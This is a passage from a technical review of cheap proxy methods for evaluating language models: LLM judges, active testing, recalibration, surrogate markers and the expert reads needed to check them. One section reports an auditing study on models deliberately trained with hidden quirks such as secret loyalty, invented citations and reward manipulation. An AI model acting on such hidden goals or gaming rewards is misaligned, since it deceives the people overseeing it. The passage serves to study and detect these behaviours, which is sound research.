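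The test used real answers from ten models. A reward model supplied the votes, and the judge was an average of ten language models' scores. After 10,000 simulated votes, random pairing had correctly certified the best model, by ruling out all the others, in 38% of runs. Choosing pairs that could still affect which model came first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

In another test, the platform mostly paired the five models that were leading at the time. PP-Rank weighted each vote by the inverse of its sampling probability, and its 90% intervals contained the true difference between two models in 88% of runs for the worst-covered pair. That figure was 40% for the votes alone without weights, and 0% for PPI++, because it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. A team that adds a judge to adaptively collected votes without changing the analysis can therefore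 get less reliable intervals than it would from the votes alone.

Sargent and colleagues also studied how much a judge can help a platform avoid comparisons that involve expensive models. In a simulation with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (the units of text that models process), PP-Rank cut the cost of running the models by 52.6% without losing precision when the judge predicted the exact probability of each vote. The saving was 14.3% with a mediocre judge and almost zero with an uninformative one. Even an excellent judge can't replace people completely. Individual votes are partly unpredictable, and the researchers prove that if the share of votes going to a pair of models shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate.

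### When the proxy improves with use

The methods so far treat the judge as fixed, but a team may improve it during an evaluation, for example by calibrating it further. Collecting cheap scores then has the second benefit of making later scores more accurate.

In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options while learning how good they are. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the value lost by spending the budget on inferior options.

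Their method first uses the cheap source on an option until the sampling error is below a chosen threshold. It then checks whether a few more cheap scores would reduce the proxy's possible bias enough to be worthwhile, and continues if so, whereas a standard method would switch to the costly source at that point. The extra scores for any option never cost more than one costly result, which limits the loss if they don't help.

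In a test with four prompts for a language task, a costly result was 500 times the price of a cheap one. Average regret was 4,023 with the new method and 5,201 without its extra cheap scores. A standard two-source method did slightly worse (5,359) than using only the costly source (5,083), but the difference is within the margin of error.

The new method requires an upper limit, set in advance, on the proxy's bias after any number of scores. In the main experiment, the researchers set the judge's improvement with a formula and gave the method a correct limit. This limit isn't known for real judges, and a team that set it too low could reject the best option without collecting the costly results that would have revealed the mistake.

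## Using earlier results to find failures and shorten an evaluation

Earlier models' scores on the same prompts are a very cheap proxy because they have already been paid for. A prior for a single rate uses only the average of these scores. ProEval, a method from Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also considers which prompts earlier models tended to fail together, so a new model's result on one prompt can change the predictions for many others.

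### How one result updates many predictions

ProEval scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and treats the new model's scores as a Gaussian process. On a fixed list of prompts, this means that every prompt has a predicted score and every pair of prompts has a covariance, which is positive if models tend to fail both or neither. The predictions are the earlier models' average scores, and the covariances come from the same data. The evaluation then repeats three steps:

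1. Choose the prompt whose result would most reduce the variance of the estimated average.
2. Run the new model on that prompt and score the answer.
3. Update the prediction for every prompt according to its covariance with the one just tested.

As a made-up example, suppose five earlier models have answered three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
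| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The variances are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The covariance is 0.2 between A and B, −0.1 between A and C, and −0.15 between B and C. Before any test, the estimated failure rate is 40%, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

Testing a prompt reduces the variance of the estimated average by

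(average of the prompt's own variance and its covariances with the others)² / (the prompt's variance + noise)

The noise term, here 0.1, allows for variation in a model's answers from run to run. For A, the average is (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.133, so the reduction is 0.133² / 0.4 = 0.044. The reduction is 0.034 for B and 0.001 for C, so the team tests A.

Suppose the new model fails on A. Its score is 1, which is 0.6 above the prediction of 0.4. Each prediction changes by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times its covariance with A (or, for A itself, its variance). The predictions become 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.05 for C. After this one test, the estimated failure rate rises from 40% to 60%, and its standard deviation falls to 18 points.

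B is the best prompt to test next. If the new model unexpectedly passes it, the predictions become 0.70, 0.30 and 0.35, and the estimate falls to 45%. The choice of prompts depends only on the covariances, not on the new model's answers, so a team can plan a whole batch in advance.

With these formulas, a kind of failure that no earlier model showed can't raise the estimate. If every earlier model passed a prompt, the prompt's variance and covariances are all zero, so its prediction is exactly 0 and stays there even if the new model fails the prompt.

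Another version of ProEval avoids this by predicting scores from the text of the prompts. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assumes that similar prompts get similar scores. This version also works on a new benchmark with no earlier results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) instead uses embeddings of the earlier models' responses, so those models don't all have to have answered the same prompts.

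### How much testing ProEval saved

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models on nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 prompts, covering mathematics, reasoning, law, images and safety ratings. Their main result is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to estimate a failure rate within one percentage point. This range comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four of the benchmarks. ProEval often needed only one or two samples.

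That count records when the error first reaches one point, which only someone who already knows the right answer can recognise. An evaluator with a new model would not know when to stop. The errors at a fixed budget are more informative. With 1% of the prompts, or 7 to 20 tests, the average errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the nine benchmarks were:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
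| Random sampling | 6.7 |
| Four active testing methods | 7.1 to 8.1 |
| ProEval's prior, prompts chosen at random | 2.7 |
| ProEval's prior, prompts chosen to reduce variance | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the prior, and a smaller part from choosing the prompts well. ProEval's error was below one point on four of the nine benchmarks and reached 6.7 points on DICES, a set of safety ratings of conversations.

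The active testing methods also use information from earlier models, but only to choose prompts, and they then weight the results to remove the bias this selection introduces. None of the methods reported the earlier models' average without testing anything. That would have been a useful comparison, because if one or two results are enough to come within a point, the average was probably already close.

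Without earlier results on the same benchmark, the gains were much less reliable. The text-based version beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its estimate of the rate on DICES was off by 26 points.

### What the theorem requires

Huang and colleagues prove that a prior learned from earlier models gives the same estimate on average as the true prior, and that the difference between the two estimates has an upper limit. They assume that every model's scores come from the same Gaussian process, that all earlier models answered the same prompts, and that there are many more earlier models than tests.

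The limit is useful only with a very large number of earlier models. Suppose a team runs ten tests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which the researchers used 1,319, and the variance of a score is at most 0.25. The team would need about 1.5 million earlier models to bring the formula's 95% limit below 100 percentage points. The experiments used at most 15. A developer could count every saved version of a model in training as a separate model, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but would rarely have 1.5 million. The case for ProEval therefore rests on its experiments. The result about averages applies over many models, so the estimate for one unusual model can still be far off.

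### When the new model is unlike the earlier ones

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was unusual in this way. After 13 tests on GSM8K, ProEval's estimate of its failure rate was off by 30 points, while the estimate from random sampling was off by 6. ProEval's estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, also had larger errors than random sampling's on several benchmarks.

To avoid such cases, ProEval can sort models into groups by their answers on other benchmarks and build the prior only from the new model's group. If fewer than three earlier models are in that group, it gives no estimate. Huang and colleagues compared this rule with others in 78 cases, each a combination of a model and a benchmark, after 20 tests:

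| Earlier models used | Cases with no estimate | Mean error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| Same group | 0 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Same group, if it has at least three | 17 | 2.74 | 1.09 |
| All, if at least one correlates with the new model at 0.7 or more | 42 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

The rule does identify risky cases. Judging from the means, the error would have averaged about 8 points in the 17 cases where ProEval abstained. But grouping created much of that risk by leaving too little data. Using every earlier model gave about the same mean error and an estimate in all 78 cases. A team that needs an estimate in every case would do better to use all the earlier models.

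Developers usually want to evaluate a model that is stronger than the earlier ones, which makes its score harder to predict. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) studied this with related methods that choose a tenth of a benchmark's questions and predict the full score from them. When the 30 earlier models were similar in ability to the new ones, the paper's best method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample of questions. When the earlier models came from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%, the best method's error rose to 10.5 points, while the random sample's was 3.1. Excluding the new model's family from the earlier models made almost no difference, so a gap in ability seems to reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar model family does.

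A correction based on prediction-powered inference kept the average error at 2.9 points even when the new models were stronger. It was less accurate than the best method when the models were similar (2.4 points compared with 1.5), so an evaluator has to judge which situation is more likely.

### Using earlier models without trusting them

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's answers, but its estimate of the new model's performance stays unbiased even if those predictions are wrong. The method describes each model's abilities with a short list of numbers, and the abilities each question requires with another list. It uses the two lists to calculate the probability of a correct answer. After each answer, it updates the new model's list and draws the next question at random,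 with higher probabilities for more informative questions.

The estimate is the average prediction plus a correction from the observed answers. As with the weighted expert reads, answers to questions that were unlikely to be drawn count for more. ProEval can't use this correction because it always tests the prompt with the highest value, so the others have no chance of being drawn.

Wu and colleagues used results from about 2,200 models as historical data and tested the method on about 2,200 models released later. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with 12,000 questions, the method used 1,500 answers to produce an interval as narrow as about 7,500 randomly chosen answers would give. The 95% intervals contained the right score close to 95% of the time for both recent and old models, and for both strong and weak ones. With only 0.1% of the historical results available, the method had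 only a small advantage over other methods.

The fivefold saving is much smaller than ProEval's 65-fold saving, but the two figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues compare the widths of intervals an evaluator can calculate without knowing the right answer. Their intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, and their smallest tests used a few hundred questions, so the method isn't designed for an evaluation with ten questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method with intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

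*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) made this trade-off before either method existed. It used a second model to predict the loss on every case and averaged the predictions. This gave weaker guarantees but smaller errors when there were few labels.

### Searching for failures

To fix a model, a developer needs examples of its failures. ProEval has a separate rule for finding them. It keeps the prompts whose predicted severity, plus an allowance for uncertainty, reaches a chosen threshold, then tests the most uncertain of these. A prompt that the model will almost certainly pass may help estimate the average, but it is very unlikely to reveal a failure.

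Across 100 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30% of the GSM8K problems chosen by this rule, compared with 7% of randomly chosen problems. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, the figures were 48% and 17%. Treating the 30% as the model's failure rate on GSM8K would overstate that rate about fourfold. The same mistake is possible in the worked example, where 53% of flagged transcripts are harmful but the estimated rate for all transcripts is 8.6%.

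ProEval can also have a language model write new prompts in the style of ones likely to cause failures. To keep the failures varied, one version assigns each new prompt a topic, favouring topics that have produced failures but also including neglected ones. The hit rate then depends on the model that writes the prompts as well as the model under test. With this version, the hit rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems was 13% when Gemma 3 27B wrote them and 28% when GPT-5 did. Neither figure estimates how often the model fails in use, because the generated problems are not a sample of what users ask.

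Guided generation didn't always find more failures. On reasoning questions, one guided version had a hit rate of 26%, while an unguided language model reached 30%, although its questions were much more alike. The answers the generator supplies can also be wrong. The researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found 8 with wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of these, so ProEval missed those failures.

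### Fairness audits with surrogate models

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. It shows that a failure exists but doesn't estimate how common it is. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts red teaming with auditing, which measures a defined property of a system. The paper's method, BAFA, measures whether a system that scores text works less well for some groups of people than others.

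For a system that detects toxic comments, the measure uses the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Unfairness is the difference in that chance between comments about two groups. The auditor already knows which comments are toxic and which group each is about, so the expense is in querying the system.

BAFA trains two small language models as surrogates for the system. Both must match the system's scores, within a tolerance, on the comments queried so far. One is trained to make the difference between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible, which gives upper and lower bounds on the difference. BAFA then queries the system on the comments where the surrogates disagree most, retrains the surrogates, and repeats until the bounds are close together.

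In a test on about 50,000 comments, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02. Stratified sampling, which draws comments at random within each group, needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. That ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The researchers had also deliberately made the system unfair by training it on data with reversed labels for marginalised groups, which produced a difference of about 0.14.

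The second test used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify people's professions from biographies. The difference between groups was only 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA needed 340 queries, about a fifth of the 1,748 that stratified sampling needed. With an allowed error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212. But the difference between groups was itself smaller than 0.05, so an auditor who assumed there was no difference would have been within the allowed error without making any queries.

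BAFA's bounds are also weaker than confidence intervals. They contain the true difference only if the surrogates can imitate the system well enough and the training finds the most extreme surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues found that surrogates imitated the system reliably only after about 500 to 750 queries. They therefore use disagreement among the surrogates to rank which comments to query, which requires less accuracy than using the surrogates' scores in place of the system's.

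### A small judge for audit agents

Proxy evaluations can also help an AI agent audit models. A 2026 experiment tested this on AuditBench, a set of language models that Anthropic researchers trained to have hidden quirks, such as secret loyalty or a tendency to invent citations. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet questioned each model and tried to identify its quirk. In some runs, the agent could also use a specialised judge, a version of the small model Gemma 2 2B trained on 413 examples to score answers for signs of misalignment.

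The agent used the judge in every audit, about seven times on average. It first did so about a quarter of the way through, and almost always used the judge to score an answer it had just obtained while following its own idea. It was using the judge to confirm suspicions rather than to decide where to look. When the instructions required early use, the agent called the judge about 16 times per audit, and in a small sample its success rate rose from 48% to 60%.

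That overall gain disappeared in a larger sample, with 25 runs per quirk. The judge clearly helped the agent find one quirk, a tendency to manipulate rewards, which the agent had rarely found alone. It clearly hurt on secret loyalty, which the agent had usually found alone. The judge's training data included examples of both quirks. The agent alone found each of two other quirks about 32% of the time. The judge raised that rate by 16 points for the quirk in its training data and lowered it by 16 points for the one that wasn't. With 25 runs in each condition, the standard error of such a difference is about 13 points, so these results are only weak evidence that the judge helps with quirks in its training data.

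The judge did not save money either. It accounted for at most about 0.02% of the cost, and the Sonnet agent for at least 97%. Requiring the agent to use the judge early increased its average number of turns from about 40 to 48 and the cost by 17%. A cheap tool could reduce the cost of such an audit only if it let the expensive agent finish sooner.

### What a clean sample can't rule out

Suppose a team screens transcripts with a judge, and experts then read a random 200 of the unflagged ones without finding any failures. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts were failures, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 1.5%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed failures is about 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of transcripts read gives approximately the same limit.

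A rate of 1.5% would mean 26 missed failures among the 1,754 unflagged transcripts in the worked example, and 15,000 among a million unflagged conversations in real use.

The sample gives almost no information about a failure that occurs once in a thousand transcripts. Even if the judge missed every such failure, experts who read 200 transcripts would have an 82% chance of finding none. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reads without a failure, which would cost $60,000 and require more transcripts than the team has. A prior could replace most of those reads only if it were equivalent to about 2,800 reads without a failure, and the judge's record on earlier systems was equivalent to only 183.

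Searching the unflagged transcripts for the most suspicious ones would be a better way to find a rare failure than sampling them at random. But if the search found nothing, the three-divided-by-n rule would not apply, because the rule requires a random sample.

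## Checking whether the trust carries over to a new system

A team learns about its judge from systems it has already evaluated. The team can apply that knowledge to a new system only if the judge makes about the same errors on the new system's outputs, which might not happen for several reasons.

### Why a judge's errors change

A new system usually writes differently from the old ones. Suppose one has the same 10% harm rate as the system in the worked example but discusses sensitive subjects in more detail, so the judge flags 12% of its harmless transcripts instead of 7.8%. The flag rate rises from 15% to 18.8%. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of 15.3%, and recalibration by flag gives 11.9%. Rogan–Gladen does worse because it divides the extra 3.8 points by Youden's J, which magnifies them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a real case on the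 benchmark MMLU-Pro, where sharing one correction between models amplified the judge's bias by 1/J and led to confident but wrong conclusions about which model was better.

Recalibration does worse when the rate of harm changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this on pairs of answers from Arena in which the first answer won about half the time. When the first answer won 30% of the labelled pairs, recalibration underestimated its win rate by 14 points, and when it won 70%, recalibration overestimated the rate by the same amount. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point. A team that doesn't know what has changed therefore can't rely on the choice of formula alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that even moderate differences in a judge's errors between models distort the results.

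A different mix of prompts can have the same effect. If a judge's specificity is 98% on everyday questions and 80% on medical ones, its overall specificity falls from 92% to 86% when the share of medical questions rises from one third to two thirds, even though the judge hasn't changed on either subject. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies recalibrations fitted on one task and applied to another, and treats their failure as a problem that arises even when nobody has optimised against the judge.

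A new system may also be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can then rank systems in reverse order, so its error rate may be lower on weaker systems than on the new one.

Some reuse can work despite these problems. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judges of AI agents, calibrating weak judges made their probabilities more accurate even for an agent left out of the calibration. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* replicated this result, but it mainly warns that every update to an agent gives an unchanged judge new kinds of output to assess, so a team needs to repeat its checks after updates.

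An updated judge is the easiest change to handle, because the experts' verdicts on old transcripts remain valid. The team in the worked example could run the new judge on its 200 labelled transcripts for $10 and recalculate everything. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of transcripts also helps explain a sudden change in flag rates. If its verdicts have changed, the judge is at least part of the cause, and if they haven't, the cause is more likely the system or its prompts.

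Teams can prepare for some differences in style by recalibrating the judge within groups of answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for judges that predict which of two answers people will prefer. Such judges are often overconfident about answers from their own model family. The method adjusts the judge's probabilities so that they are approximately right within many overlapping groups, such as long answers or answers from one family, and not only on average. This made the judges more accurate and reduced errors even in groups that the researchers had not specified. The method guarantees this calibration only for groups that the available features can distinguish, so a system with an entirely new style could still cause errors.

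### How a useful proxy can point the wrong way

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent irregular heartbeats, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. Although the drugs improved the proxy, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

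*Criteria for surrogate end points* named this kind of result the surrogate paradox. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, explains that it can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome have a strong positive correlation. Many surrogates do work. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose, and which later proved to reduce deaths from heart disease. They contrast it with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which cleared plaque from the brain but, they write, did not help patients.

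VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They apply to AI evaluation with little change:

- Could the treatment do harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate? A new model might write more clearly, which the judge rewards, but also invent more sources, which the judge doesn't check.
- Could something else explain the correlation between surrogate and outcome? Judges and experts may agree mainly because both pass more answers to easy questions.
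- Could the treatment improve the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it? A model might gain points on casual conversation, while the judge's scores predict expert opinion only on technical questions.

The second possibility is enough to produce the paradox. In this made-up example, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and within each half the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the experts':

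| | Judge passes | Experts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, easy questions | 95% | 95% |
| Old system, hard questions | 25% | 25% |
| Old system, all questions | 60% | 60% |
| New system, easy questions | 98% | 93% |
| New system, hard questions | 40% | 21% |
| New system, all questions | 69% | 57% |

The judge's score rises by 9 points while the experts' score falls by 3. The correlation between their verdicts falls only from 0.51 to 0.46, so a team that monitored only the correlation would see little reason for concern.

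When a new study measures only the surrogate, Hsiao and colleagues suggest asking how much the relationship found in the earlier study would have to change to reverse the conclusion. Their method generates many relationships close to that one and calculates the treatment's effect under each. If only very different relationships imply harm, the conclusion is fairly safe.

A team can do a simple version of this check by hand. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a new system's transcripts, compared with 15% of the old system's shared sample. Under the old recalibration, the new system's harm rate is 7.5% and the old system's is 10%, so the new system looks safer. But it would be no safer if 5.2% of its unflagged transcripts were harmful, instead of the 2.4% estimated for the old system. Even for the old system, the 95% interval for that share ran from 1% to 6%, which includes 5.2%, so the conclusion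 is fragile. Among flagged transcripts, the harmful share would have to rise from 53% to 79% to close the gap, which is much less plausible. If experts read transcripts from the new system, they should therefore include plenty of unflagged ones.

### Testing a recalibration on each new system

*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses a small number of costly results to test whether a recalibration still works:

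1. Collect judge scores and costly scores for one system, and fit a recalibration.
2. Run the judge on the new system's outputs and recalibrate its scores.
3. Get costly scores for a random sample of those outputs. The paper recommends 50 to 200.
4. Average H minus the recalibrated score over the sample, and test whether the result differs significantly from zero.

If the test finds no significant difference, the team uses the recalibrated scores for the new system. Otherwise, the team fits a new recalibration or reports no level for that system. ProEval also gives no estimate when it has too few comparable models, but this check is based on earlier results rather than a test on the new benchmark.

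The long-run average of H minus the recalibrated score is the error in the estimated average, so the estimate is unbiased if this average is zero. In the made-up example of easy and hard questions, a recalibration fitted to the old system predicts that experts will pass 65% of the new system's answers. They actually pass 57%, and with enough labels the test would detect this shift of −8 points.

The paper tried this on its Arena benchmark of five systems and 4,961 prompts. The first system was Llama 3.3 70B. The second was the same model with a different random seed, and the third was the same model with a different system prompt. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 was the costly rater, so the benchmark measures how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not how well either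 represents human raters.

The 99% ranking accuracy given earlier was for costly labels on 5% of the prompts. The average across all sample sizes and label budgets was 94%. The fourteenfold saving excludes the transfer checks, which the paper estimates would initially add 10% to 20% to the cost. Recalibration improved the scores more than the ranking, because the raw judge already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. But 95% intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the full method contained it about 95% of the time.

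The three systems most like the original passed the check, and the unhelpful one failed. The recalibrated judge had overrated the unhelpful system by an average of 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale (a shift of −0.31), although it still ranked last. This failure was easy to catch because about 30 labels would have been enough to detect a shift that large 80% of the time, even if the differences between H and the recalibrated score varied as much as a 0-to-1 scale normally allows (a standard deviation of 0.5).

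A test on programming problems examined a more realistic mistake, letting GPT-4o mini judge its own code. The check found a statistically significant shift of −0.065. The paper advises against letting a model judge itself without this check.

A judge whose errors average zero might still overrate medical answers by 10 points and underrate legal ones by 10. If users later asked more medical questions, those errors would no longer cancel. Testing separately by subject or by score band can reveal this, but each test then has fewer labels. Medical statisticians have a similar concern that a good surrogate result can mask harm to individual patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work that bounds the share of patients for whom this happens.

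A recalibration can also fail when the new system's scores fall outside the range of the labelled ones. For example, if no labelled answer scored above 80, an isotonic curve is flat above 80 and gives a 95 the same estimate as an 80. *Causal Judge Evaluation* treats more than 5% of scores outside the range as a warning sign.

### What 50 expert reads can detect

In the worked example, the recalibrated score is 53.3% for a flagged transcript and 2.4% for an unflagged one. H minus this score has a variance of 0.0569. To detect a shift of size Δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

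n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0569 / Δ²

| Expert reads on the new system | Cost | Shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,000 | 9.4 points |
| 100 | $2,000 | 6.7 points |
| 200 | $4,000 | 4.7 points |
| 495 | $9,900 | 3.0 points |

A shift of 9 points is almost as large as the harm rate. Suppose experts read 50 transcripts from a new system, 8 of them flagged, and the recalibration predicts 5.25 harmful ones. If the experts find 7, the shift is 3.5 points and the check passes. It would fail if they found 10. The 95% interval for the 3.5-point shift runs from about −3 to 10 points, so passing shows only that the judge hasn't become drastically worse.

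Testing several systems makes the check less sensitive unless the team collects more reads. The benchmark tested four systems and lowered the significance level for each to 1.25% to limit false alarms. At that level, 50 reads are enough to detect a shift of 11.3 points.

A team that wants positive evidence of a good match should assume the match is poor until it has evidence otherwise, as Dubois and colleagues do when they ask whether two graders are equivalent. It could require the whole 95% interval for the shift to lie within 3 points of zero. Even if the true shift were zero, the team would need about 660 reads for an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

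The recalibration also has its own error, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the original system, because it comes from only 200 transcripts. A large check on the new system might therefore find a shift that was already present on the original system. The source of the shift doesn't matter for estimating the new system's harm rate, since the estimate is wrong either way, but the shift doesn't by itself show that the new system changed the judge's behaviour.

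A prior centred on 8% was worth 183 expert reads when the judge's bias varied by 2 points between systems. To measure the shift on a new system that precisely without data from past systems, experts would have to read about 142 of its transcripts. The check would therefore take more than three quarters as many reads as the prior was supposed to replace.

The reads collected for the check can also correct the estimate of the harm rate. Adding the measured shift to the recalibrated average gives a prediction-powered estimate, which with 495 reads has a standard error of about 1.1 points whether the check passes or fails. A team with enough reads to confirm the old recalibration closely can therefore estimate the harm rate without assuming that the recalibration still holds. For a single system, it is usually best to use the reads to correct the estimate and to treat a failed check as a warning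 that something has changed.

### Pooling the checks

Checking is more worthwhile when a team evaluates many systems, because each check is also evidence about the next system. Suppose the team has checked ten systems with 50 reads each for a total of $10,000, which is about what it costs to detect a 3-point shift on one system. If the true shifts vary by 2 points between systems, these checks provide a prior for the shift on an eleventh system that is worth about 100 reads, and the team can reuse it for later systems of the same kind. Adding 50 reads on the eleventh system gives an estimate of its shift with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which would take about 150 reads without the earlier checks.

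The spread of 2 points is the weak point, because ten small checks can't establish it. Each measured shift has a standard error of 3.4 points, so most of the variation between them is noise. A test on the ten results would have about an 81% chance of showing that the shifts differed if the true spread were 5 points, but only a 19% chance if it were 2 points. The pooled checks can rule out a very erratic judge, but they can't distinguish a consistent judge from a moderately variable one.

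Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, use several completed medical studies to estimate the probability of the surrogate paradox in a new study that measures only the surrogate. Their method allows the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome to differ in the new study from those in the earlier ones. They apply it to trials of schizophrenia treatments.

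Pooling also assumes that the new system is the same kind of system as the old ones. Ten checks on ordinary updates provide little evidence about the first system that a developer trains to score well with the judge.

### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

A team with too few reads to determine how the judge behaves may still be able to limit how bad it could plausibly be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into its estimate. It looks for the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) that together make the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping the judge's error rates within set intervals.

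By default, the intervals are the middle 75% of the posterior distributions for the two rates, with flat priors. In the worked example, they would run from 67% to 87% for sensitivity and from about 6% to 11% for false alarms. More labels narrow the intervals.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A 9% reduction is useful but modest, about the same as the gain from adding 10% more labels.

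Wrong limits cause an error that more data can't remove, so the method tends to be more accurate than an unrestricted estimate in small samples but less accurate in large ones. Shen and colleagues derive the size of this error for the case where the analyst fixes both error rates at exact values. With the worked example's numbers, setting the false-alarm rate one point too high makes the estimated harm rate almost one point too low. Setting the sensitivity one point too high lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 points, because few transcripts are harmful.

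Their experiments took the limits from labelled outputs of the system under evaluation, and they leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work. The method also returns a single best estimate. For a new system with no expert reads, it is more honest to report the whole range of harm rates that the assumed limits allow. The ends of the range come from the Rogan–Gladen formula:

| Assumed error rates | Harm rate if the judge flags 12% | Harm rate if the judge flags 6% |
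|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 58% to 92%, false alarms 5% to 13% | 0% to 13% | 0% to 2% |
| Sensitivity 50% to 95%, false alarms 2% to 15% | 0% to 21% | 0% to 8% |

The first row uses the 95% intervals from the original system, and the second allows for a new system on which the judge behaves somewhat differently. Both ignore sampling error in the flag rate, which is small with thousands of judge scores. Suppose the team investigates any system whose true rate might exceed 12%. If the judge flags 12% of outputs, the true rate could be above or below that threshold under either set of limits. If it flags 6%, the true rate is below the threshold under both, and the team can decide without any expert reads.

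The upper end of the estimated harm rate depends heavily on the lowest false-alarm rate the team considers possible. If at least 5% of harmless transcripts trigger a flag, a 6% flag rate leaves room for very little real harm. If false alarms could be as rare as 2%, most of those flags could be genuine. A team that sets this minimum too high could therefore underestimate the real harm.

### Selecting and training on proxy scores

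The checks so far apply to new systems that were developed without using the judge. But a developer may also use the judge to improve a system, by having it pick the best of several answers or by training on its scores. Both methods favour answers that the judge overrates as well as answers that are good, so the usual relationship between judge and expert scores may not hold for the resulting answers.

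Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, predict how much people will benefit from mild selection before anyone carries it out. They need a set of items that several people have rated, along with the proxy's scores. Their formula is

gain in human score ≈ A√d + Bd

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly the selection changes the mix of items. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. B shows whether the benefit grows faster or slower as selection gets stronger, and depends largely on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are.

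For example, suppose the correlation is 0.5, human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and B is −0.3. Then A is 0.71, and the predicted gain is 0.07 at d = 0.01 and 0.19 at d = 0.10. Ten times as much selection, measured by d, gives less than three times the gain. Two judges with the same correlation can have different values of B, so we can't tell from correlation alone when selection will stop helping.

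In one test, a GPT-4o judge scored summaries that people had also rated. Giving more weight to summaries with high judge scores raised the average human score by 0.068 at d = 0.10, and the predicted gains were off by 0.012 on average. In all three transfers tested, values of A and B from one dataset predicted the gain on another better than assuming no gain, and adding ratings from the new dataset improved the predictions further. These values are therefore reasonable priors, but a new judge or judge prompt requires a fresh calibration.

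The method covers only weak selection. Choi and colleagues checked it up to d = 0.10, but choosing the better of two answers normally gives a d of about 0.19. When they trained a model on a reward model's preferences, the gain was only about half what ideal selection of the same strength would have produced. They measured the gain with a second reward model, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

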